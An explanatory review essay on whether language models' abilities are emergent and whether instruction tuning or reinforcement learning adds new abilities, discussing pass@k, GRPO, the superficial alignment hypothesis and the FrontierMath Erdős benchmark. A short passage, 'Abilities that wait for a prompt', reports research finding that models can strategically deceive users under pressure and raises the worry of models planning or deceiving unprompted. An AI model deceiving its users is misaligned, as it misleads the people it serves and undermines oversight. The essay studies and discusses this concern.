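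Some evidence on mechanisms points the other way. Berti and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2025) looked inside models that were inferring a simple rule from examples. If the prompt contains "dog cat dog" and "pen sky pen", and then "tree lamp", the next word should be "tree", because the pattern is ABA. Yang and colleagues found components in the early layers that mark each word as an A or a B, others in the middle layers that determine which letter comes next, and others in the late layers that turn the letter back into a word. A simple decoder could read the letter from the model's internal state with over 98% accuracy, even for words not used to build the decoder.

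They found this arrangement in models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It was not robustly present in the older GPT-2 models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters and did poorly on the task. Berti and colleagues, who follow Krakauer and colleagues in asking for a mechanism, think a discovery like this makes emergence more convincing. In-context learning would then be a prime candidate for an emergent ability rather than an alternative to one. Havlík also thinks that explaining performance by in-context learning does not count against the emergence of the models' abilities, though his argument does not depend on a particular mechanism.

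### Models that came later

Berti and colleagues question whether the study is still relevant, since its models predate systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose training used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. They cite o3's score of 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, higher than human experts' score.

This doesn't refute the finding about base models. o3 had a great deal of further training, and Lu and colleagues would ask how closely that training resembled the test. Bonial and colleagues do ask this about tuned models in general. They extend their theory to "thinking models", which write out their reasoning, but their evidence is mostly about older systems. For example, on a test of spotting social blunders, the best models were versions of Flan-T5, which dates from 2022. They scored 0.4, while children aged nine to eleven scored 0.82. Bonial and colleagues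 also exclude agents and models with tools from their claims, because feedback and outside computation can change what a system can do.

The newer scores are a bigger problem for the forecast in the Bath press release that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Someone who relied on that forecast in 2024 would have been badly prepared for what the next models could do. Someone could still argue that o3's answers only look like reasoning, or that it gained its skills from training rather than size, though developers do train their models further.

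### Abilities that wait for a prompt

Lu and colleagues were mainly worried about a different kind of surprise, in which a model gets larger and starts to plan or deceive without being asked. Their results are somewhat reassuring, because if a model needs examples or an explicit request before it does anything complicated, the user decides when it uses the ability. They therefore advise users to state exactly what they want and to give examples for all but the simplest tasks.

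Tayyar Madabushi applied the same reasoning to a report that language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure. He thought this behavior resulted from careful prompting, which in-context learning makes possible, and not from an active attempt to deceive. He may be right about the model's motives, but a prompt can put a model under pressure without asking it to lie, so a model that depends on prompts may still do things its users didn't ask for.

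Berti and colleagues agree that in-context learning is stronger in larger models and can develop gradually. But according to Bonial and colleagues, the 2024 study attributes emergent abilities to in-context learning becoming more powerful until, at a critical point, the model can solve a specific task. A forecaster may therefore know that the next model will make better use of examples without knowing which tasks it will become able to solve. Wei and colleagues said nobody could predict those tasks from the smaller models.

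Prompting techniques also improve. Berti and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, greatly improved large models' results on maths word problems. It required no change to the models, so a tester who had tried every known kind of prompt before this one was discovered could still have underestimated what those models could do.

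## Does instruction tuning add abilities? The comparison of 90 tuned models

Instruction tuning could make a model more capable, or only easier to prompt. The 2024 study favoured the second view, because base models given examples solved many of the same tasks as tuned models given none. In 2025 Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this more directly by instruction-tuning base models 90 times and comparing the tuned models with the originals. They concluded that tuning does not lead to "fundamentally novel capabilities". Their scores support this for tasks unlike those in the tuning data, but not for every task they tried.

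### Five ways to test one model

The base models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The researchers used 37 of the 62 datasets mentioned earlier, covering tasks such as translation, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned each model on 20,000 examples, using each example once. Commercial tuning is much more extensive and usually adds reinforcement learning, so the results apply to the basic form of instruction tuning. The advantage of this simpler setup is that the researchers knew exactly which tasks each model had been tuned on.

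The researchers tested the base model without examples, the base model with correct examples, and the tuned model without examples. The other two settings used a variant called SampleGen, which they had tuned to write two solved examples of a task before answering. In one of its training texts, the task is to work out whether Jennifer or Lindsey is feeling unwell, and the response gives two similar puzzles about other people, with solutions, before the answer. The researchers scored SampleGen's own answers, then gave the base model the examples SampleGen had written and scored the base model's answers.

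SampleGen is useful here because a tuned model may beat its base model either by being better at the task or by being better at recognising which task the user wants. The base model has had no extra training, so if SampleGen's examples help it, they must do so by showing what the task is. On school maths problems, the examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.7% to 52%. On questions about social situations, they raised it from 37% to 54%, compared with 64% for genuine examples. Neither task was in the tuning data.

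The main results for the same model, averaged over three tuning runs, include these (in %):

| Test | In the tuning data? | Random baseline | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | Yes | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | Related tasks | 50 | 52 | 51 | 62 |
| Choosing a story's ending | Related tasks | 50 | 51 | 82 | 82 |
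| Social situations | No | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| Logical deduction | No | 20 | 19 | 29 | 27 |
| School maths problems | No | 25 | 0.7 | 58 | 51 |
| Strange Stories | No | 50 | 38 | 53 | 50 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Causal judgement | No | 50 | 47 | 50 | 46 |

The base model's 0.7% on the four-option maths problems is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't measure the model's arithmetic. The model must mostly have failed to give an answer in the required form, and a few examples fixed that. Someone who saw only the two columns of scores without examples would conclude that tuning had taught the model maths.

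Mistral shows the reverse. Its score on the maths problems fell from 30% to 2% after tuning, while the base model with examples scored 62%. In one output that Bigoulaeva and colleagues print, the tuned model gives the correct answer, 48, but then adds meaningless sums, so it gets no credit under exact-match scoring. On other tests, the tuned Mistral listed all the options with a tick or cross emoji beside each, which also interfered with the scoring.

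### What a correlation between scores can show

The paper's main argument is that tuned models do well on the tests where their base models do well. It measures this with the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the tests from worst to best for each model and compares the two orders. If d is the difference between a test's two ranks and n is the number of tests, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). It equals 1 if the orders are identical and is near 0 if they are unrelated.

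A rank correlation doesn't measure how much scores change. Suppose a base model scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on five tests, and the tuned model scores 30, 50, 70, 80 and 95. The order is the same, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1. But with a pass mark of 60, the base model passes none of the tests and the tuned model passes three.

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues later cite the statistically significant correlation as an indication that tuning "does not significantly alter the ability" of models. But a significant correlation only means that the agreement between the two orders is unlikely to be luck. It doesn't rule out large changes in scores, such as the one from 37% to 81% on SNLI.

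The correlation is also weak evidence that the tuned model's limits come from its own base model. Across all 21 tests, the rank correlation between the published scores of the larger tuned Llama 2 and those of its base model when prompted with examples is about 0.68. With Mistral's base model, which a different company trained, in place of Llama 2's, it is about 0.65. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something the two base models share. Both may have learned from similar web text, which would fit the researchers' theory, or some tests may be easier for any model.

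The results are less clear in a smaller set of runs on sentence inference. The correlation between the ordinary tuned model and SampleGen was 0.78. Between SampleGen and the base model using SampleGen's own examples, it was only 0.36, which is not statistically significant, although one might expect these two to agree best. The researchers suspect that they had too few tests.

### Ornate prompts, Gaelic and neutral labels

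Bigoulaeva and colleagues then made the prompts harder. They reasoned that if tuned models handled these prompts no better than base models did, the two probably worked in the same way. For the social-situations test, they had ChatGPT rewrite the plain "Question" and "Options" format in six increasingly pompous versions, the last of which includes the words "the subsequent conundrum is hereby articulated".

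The models' scores did not fall at the same rate, although the researchers describe the results as a continued correlation. With the first rewrite, the base model with examples fell from 64% to 52%, while the ordinary tuned model rose from 61% to 62%. With the most pompous version, they scored 48% and 53%. SampleGen fell further than either, to 40%. Ordinary tuning therefore made the model less sensitive to odd wording, at least on this test.

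With the prompt in Scottish Gaelic, every version of the model scored between 33% and 35%, close to the random baseline of 33%. Models that couldn't read Gaelic well enough would be expected to score this way, so the result can't show whether the versions would solve the task in the same way if they could read the prompt.

Another control replaced informative labels such as "premise" and "hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". A model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse with neutral labels. In a single run, the base model with examples got worse on 12 of 19 tests and SampleGen on 11. The paper concludes that performance deteriorates in both, although this was true of only slightly more than half the tests. When choosing a story's ending, for example, SampleGen rose from 76% to 89% while the base model fell from 81% to 61%.

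### Tasks that the base model cannot solve

A stronger claim in the paper, which does not depend on correlation, is that tuned models could not solve any task that base models could not solve when given examples. "Solve" means scoring significantly above the random baseline. Six of the 21 tests were unlike anything in the tuning data, and on all six the tuned version of the larger Llama 2 did slightly worse than the base version given examples. Both versions had some success with social situations, logical deduction and the maths problems, but did little better than chance on the other three.

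This is the best evidence in the paper that tuning makes existing abilities easier to use. But only three of the tests could have refuted this claim, because a tuned model can gain the ability to do a task only if its base model fails at it. A trend across three hard tests is weak evidence for a general limit on what tuning can do.

The paper's follow-up contains a counterexample to the claim, if the claim covers all tasks. The researchers tuned models on everything except sentence inference, the group of tasks in which they place QNLI. The larger Llama 2 then scored 66% on QNLI, where random guessing would score 50%. Its base model scored 52% when given examples. The smaller Llama 2 scored 59% and Mistral 60%, while their base models scored 51% or 52% with examples.

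One possible explanation is that the model learned most of the skill from similar tasks. QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and the tuning data included questions about passages. In that case the model may not have gone far beyond its training, but tuning still gave it an ability that examples in the prompt had not brought out. Tayyar Madabushi would probably not call this ability emergent, since he excludes abilities that a model was trained on directly. It is a gain by the ordinary standard of doing the task reliably above chance.

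Whether a base model appears able to solve a task also depends on how many examples it is given. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models learn artificial languages from examples. Models with room for only 2,000 or 4,000 tokens filled their prompts before reaching the limit of what they could learn this way, while models with room for 128,000 tokens reached that limit. Llama 2 has room for about 4,000 tokens, so it might have solved QNLI if more examples had fit.

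The choice of tuning tasks may also matter. When the tasks only involved producing text, as in translation, the larger Llama 2 averaged 54% on QNLI. Adding language-understanding tasks other than sentence inference raised the average to 66%, adding a different inference task to 68%, and adding QNLI itself to 74%. The order was the same on a second inference test. The trend was not statistically significant, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute to having only two target tasks. If the trend is real, tuning teaches more than how to read instructions, because otherwise the choice of tasks should matter little.

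The researchers did not check whether the pretraining text contained test questions, a problem called contamination. Meta and Mistral have not published that text, and the models could have memorised some answers from it. A base model and its tuned version could then succeed on the same tests without sharing any skill beyond memory.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that tuning adds little was already influential. *LIMA* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, named it the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that further training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small amount of tuning should be enough. The researchers therefore tuned a base model on only 1,000 prompts about varied subjects, with answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, and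 it became a strong instruction follower.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, got similar behaviour from even less suitable data. They trained one model on responses alone, and it still learned to follow instructions. They trained another only on requests for poems and the poems themselves, and it also wrote recipes. Neither dataset shows how an instruction for a recipe relates to a recipe, so the base model must already have connected the two. The researchers also wrote a simple rule-based language model by hand and combined its probabilities with those of a base model. The combined model followed instructions, although the base model had no further training.

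Some later studies suggest that tuning can even do harm. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh et al., 2024) reports that tuning a small set of added parameters only taught models how to begin a response and which stylistic words to use, while tuning all the parameters made their knowledge worse. But prompting does not fully replace tuning. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) finds that a base model given three examples of good style and a general instruction becomes much better at following instructions but still trails tuned models on standard tests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such experiments show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of ordinary tuning is superficial.

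The hypothesis doesn't say what counts as already having a capability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on program length. Let C(T, δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T, δ | θ) the length of the shortest such program that can also use a model with parameters θ. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long without a model, but with a good one it might need only a prompt, a small set of training examples or a few changes to the parameters.

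Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper limits. They studied maths, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to get strong performance from a model. They did not count the effort of finding a program, which can be large even when the program is short.

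They also compared models before and after post-training, meaning instruction tuning and whatever follows it. Base models could already reach strong scores, but getting their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. If the definition of an ability allows any program, the base model already had the ability, and post-training added it only if the program must be about as short as an ordinary request. A gigabyte can hold the text of a thousand long books, so when a program is that large, it is hard to say that the ability was in the model rather than in the program.

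This also explains why critics could reject the hypothesis while accepting much of its evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite two such critics, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more tuning. The critics took "already has the capability" to mean that a little tuning should get the model to its best score, but defenders of the hypothesis need only claim that a little tuning gets it to a good score.

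### Right answers to the wrong instruction

Tuned models can do many tasks from an instruction alone, but they may do so without using what the instruction means. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) nevertheless infers that they understand the instruction. It treats instruction tuning as a machine counterpart of human instruction following, and says that tuned models can match larger untuned ones "simply by understanding the instruction".

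In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this by giving models both sensible and bad instructions for the same task. The models had to judge, yes or no, whether a second sentence follows from a first, for example whether "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" follows from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". Some prompts sensibly asked whether one can infer the second sentence. Others asked whether the text was sports news, or inserted a remark about overboiling bonito flakes. Whatever the prompt asked, the researchers scored the answer on whether the second sentence followed.

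Models that received the irrelevant remark learned from examples just as fast as those that received a proper instruction, whereas a person who understood the instructions should do best with the sensible ones. With 16 examples, GPT-3 did about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant prompts. It did clearly worse only when the prompt contained the two sentences and nothing else.

These results do not quite show that the models failed to understand the prompts, because a sensible person might also follow the examples when 16 solved cases contradict the instruction. The tests without examples are better evidence, because the instruction is then the only guide to the task. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an instruction-tuned model, was about as accurate with misleading instructions as with proper ones, although its tuning had included no sentence-inference tasks. T0++, a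 larger version tuned on more datasets, distinguished between all the kinds of prompt, but Webson and Pavlick still thought it did too well with the bad ones. A model that judges inference when asked about sports news has not followed the instruction, even if its answer happens to be useful.

Min and colleagues (2022) found that models learn just as well from examples with wrong answers as from examples with right ones. The models seem to learn from the examples what the questions look like and which answers are possible. SampleGen's examples could therefore have helped the base model even if they contained mistakes, so the base model's scores show that SampleGen can recognise the kind of task, but not that it can solve it.

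The reverse test makes the instruction the only possible source of the right answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to models in plain English, with no examples of the languages. The rules combined features that are rare or absent in real languages, so familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong output. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning.

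At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The effect was weaker in the base model, but the researchers think that word patterns alone are a poor explanation even there. They explicitly claim only that models can sometimes use the meaning of an instruction, not that they understand as people do. Success on some rules is enough to support this claim, and the T0 results don't contradict it, because a model that can use an instruction's meaning may still ignore it when an easier guess is available.

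### Instructions inside the model

Researchers can also look for the instruction in the model's internal states. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave models the same adjective with different instructions, such as to state its comparative or antonym. They recorded the internal state at the last token of the instruction and inserted it into a run that contained only the adjective. This made the right answer more likely, so the state carried usable information about the task. A simple classifier (a probe) could identify the task from such states with over 98% accuracy, and it worked for base models as well as tuned ones.

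According to the researchers, the tuned models differ in the next step, where the state at the end of the instruction helps select which later parts of the network process the adjective. They conclude that this selection requires instruction tuning. If so, a base model would register the instruction but not use it to direct the rest of the computation. The researchers could test this mechanism only in models with 1 billion parameters, so it may not hold for larger ones.

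The probe could also achieve its high accuracy by detecting particular words instead of the task, since an instruction to give an antonym usually contains the word "antonym" or something close to it. The researchers reworded each instruction 200 times, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses a stricter method, with matched wording for different intentions and a comparison probe given only which words occur. It similarly concludes that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

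*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found the same gap outside instruction following, and found that tuning can narrow or widen it. The study compared six base models with their tuned versions by asking them whether statements with and without a "not" were true. Probes could read the correct answer from every model's internal states almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly, and tuning corrected their answers.

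When he asked the models whether German texts were by a human or an AI, the probes again did well, but tuning made the answers worse, lowering d′ by an average of 0.34. This measure is the distance, in standard deviations, between a judge's evidence for the two kinds of text, and a bias towards answering "human" does not affect it. Some models treated human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

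A base model may represent whether a statement is true and still answer wrongly. Tuning that corrects its answers adds an ability if "ability" means answering correctly, but not if it means having the information. Laubrock considers his results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as text representation is concerned. But he found that the changes reach into the early and middle layers, so they are not just a new style applied at the end.

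In a final experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of news texts to a model's tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers about chat messages became systematically wrong.

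## Does reinforcement learning add abilities? Reasoning models and repeated sampling

Instruction tuning gives a model good answers to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a program only grades the model's own attempts. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 get much of their skill from this training. Researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only selects from those the base model already had. Much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts they allow the base model.

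### Learning from one's own attempts

In GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

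If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens mostly on the hardest problems, where the model would need to learn something new. A problem the model solves once in 100 tries yields at least one right answer in about 8% of groups of eight, while a problem it solves once in a million tries almost never does.

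In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed the effect on a task simple enough to measure exactly. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time. It made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to produce the quotation.

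### How many attempts count

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a base model that is right once in 100 samples, this gives:

| Samples (k) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1% | 10% | 63% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The model is the same in every column, but someone who allows it one attempt will say it can't solve the problem, while someone who allows it 256 will say it nearly always can.

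A model's score on a test is its average over the problems, so training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and reinforcement learning raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 69 samples.

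To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n answers, count the number c that are right, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n include a right one. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was right and 0 if none was, so one lucky answer can change the result at the largest k on a pass@k curve.

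### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six sets of problems, from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a competition for American school students. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and on problems with pictures, although those starting models had already had some tuning.

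Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way (scores in %):

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
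| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but the share of new problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points.

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model missed only one of these. The researchers also found that a base model gave high probabilities to its trained version's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, and that the base models limit what such training can achieve.

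Some of their own scores are less clear. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On a set of 500 easier competition problems, all six trained versions did slightly better than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six were also slightly ahead on the new problems from the harder set. Each difference amounts to a few problems, so it would be safer to conclude that the base model and a moderately trained one solve about the same number after 256 attempts.

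The base models had no worked examples in their prompts and, as Yue and colleagues note, often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. As with instruction tuning, some of the rise in pass@1 may therefore come from learning what kind of answer is wanted. On the 500 easier problems, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 steps and by only two more points in the next 300, as one would expect if the model mainly had to learn the format.

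Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every k tested. This suggests that pass@k can detect new abilities.

### Right answers by luck

If a checker looks only at the final answer, a model with enough attempts will sometimes be right by accident. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. The starting model solved every question at least once in 8,192 samples, but random guessing among the 30 answers would already have a pass@256 of more than 99.9%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a single random guess is right 0.1% of the time, but 1,024 guesses will include the right answer 64% of the time. A score at large k should therefore be compared with the success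 rate of k random guesses, not of one.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' written-out reasoning themselves. Among grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had solved 25, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model had done so for 23 out of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one valid solution for 5 out of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Most of the base model's rare successes were therefore probably not guesses, though the AIME numbers are very small.

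Even reading the reasoning is not a perfect safeguard. One of the paper's two examples of correct reasoning by a base model answers a question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation but makes two addition errors, getting 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73.

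Yue and colleagues found that the curves also crossed for programming, where passing the tests by luck is much harder, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning too many chances to succeed. This limit would reduce lucky guesses, but it would also end many of the curves before the base model catches up.

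### Possible, reliable and findable answers

If a model "can" give any answer that it might possibly produce, then even a very bad model can produce any proof or program that fits within the length limit, because language models give some probability to every token. This definition is useless without a limit on the number of attempts, and the result then depends on which limit is chosen. Yue and colleagues chose limits that are practical for a laboratory, up to 1,024 samples.

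Dragoi and colleagues propose a definition of ability based on reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least a proportion τ of the time. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model on five kinds of maths problem and tested it on unfamiliar variants. Before training, it was right at least 80% of the time on only 1% of the problems. GRPO raised this to 12%, and the best of the five algorithms they tried raised it to 23%. By this standard, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by being able to do something, reinforcement learning added a great deal.

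Under a third definition, a model has an ability if someone who doesn't already know the answer could find it among the model's attempts. Researchers who measure pass@k have the answer key, but a user with 256 different answers, one of them right, may be no better off than before. Picking the most common answer helps only if the right one is more common than any wrong one, which is unlikely when it appears 1% of the time. If a computer can check each attempt and discard the failures, the base model from the worked example becomes part of a system that solves its problem 92% of the time. The ability then belongs to the model and the checker together, and using it takes up to 256 times as much computation as generating a single answer. By this definition, the same base model could be able to write a program that passes given tests but unable to make a medical diagnosis, even if it were right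 equally often at both.

### When training builds something new

Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an early reply to Yue and colleagues with ProRL, a project that trained models with reinforcement learning for longer. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training can enable models to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with more training. In their own run, pass@256 fell steadily as training continued, so longer training alone is probably not enough.

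Abdulsalam and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could check every step. They invented rules for replacing letters with strings (b can become dff, for example), and the model had to apply the rules backwards until only one letter was left. They trained a model from scratch on chains of single steps, then rewarded it for correctly formatted answers that ended on the right letter. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve many of the problems one step at a time. To solve these, the model had to find shortcuts, such as turning bae directly into a instead of turning ae into c and then bc into a.

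The pretraining text contained no shortcuts. The two hardest levels had 16 problems each, and the base model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, although its training had not included those two levels. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500.

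The researchers also tried training the model on its own successful answers, which improved performance faster at first but then stalled. This method trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including any invalid steps. Reinforcement learning also uses failed answers to the same problem, so it discourages steps that occur mostly in failures.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the base model practically never uses. But with a higher length limit, the base model might have reached the same letter by ordinary steps, so although it clearly lacked the shortcuts, it may have been able to solve the problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely found the short solutions even in 1,024 attempts.

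Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning mainly makes it succeed more often. If the model has the component skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught a model two functions, f and g, but withheld examples of f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. In Qu's own tests on three small models, a model that had mastered every component still failed to improve if it never happened to produce a complete solution during training. A little training on worked combinations before reinforcement learning allowed such models to start improving.

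Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy for real maths problems. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than at the start. Because a teacher supplied the missing solutions, the result does not show that reinforcement learning would have discovered them alone.

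Clay and colleagues found that models could also learn behaviour they had almost never shown before if the reward gave partial credit, for example for text that resembled the target quotation. Partial credit gives higher scores to failures that are closer to success, so some of the information comes from whoever designed the reward.

Other papers from 2026 report gains but stop at fairly small values of k. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with 16, and takes this as a sign that the agent learned more than the starting model knew. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so these results may not conflict with theirs. *INFUSER*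 (2026) tested its own training method with up to 128 attempts. The trained model stayed ahead of its base model on four sets of maths problems, but on a test of general reasoning the curves crossed at k = 4.

### Problems that nobody had solved

If models only extrapolate from patterns in their training data, as Bonial and colleagues hold, open mathematical problems should be a severe test, because the data can't contain a solution nobody has found. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 such problems, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

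Every model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

In one of the two, the task is to take n different whole numbers, add them in pairs, and count the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, though both bounds hold only up to a constant factor.

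Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, in which Astra solved three more problems. It solved one, which dates from 1931, in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three. The number of problems Astra "can" solve therefore depends on the number of attempts, as with pass@k. But luck is a much weaker explanation here, because correctly guessing whether a conjecture is true doesn't produce a proof. A single failure by another model is weak evidence that it can't solve a particular problem, since Astra also failed most of its attempts at two of the problems it eventually solved, but the other models' failure on all 68 is more informative. Astra itself failed two to five times on most of the remaining problems.

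By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. They do not count towards any model's score, because they were not made under the benchmark's rules. In the benchmark's paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that most evidence of this kind doesn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave it unclear how much the work cost or how much mathematicians helped. Epoch AI's fixed-budget run avoids these issues, but it metered Astra at another model's prices, so Astra's failed attempts actually cost over $500 each. Epoch AI corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

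Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten earlier OpenAI results. For this benchmark, 50 of the formal statements came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the rest.

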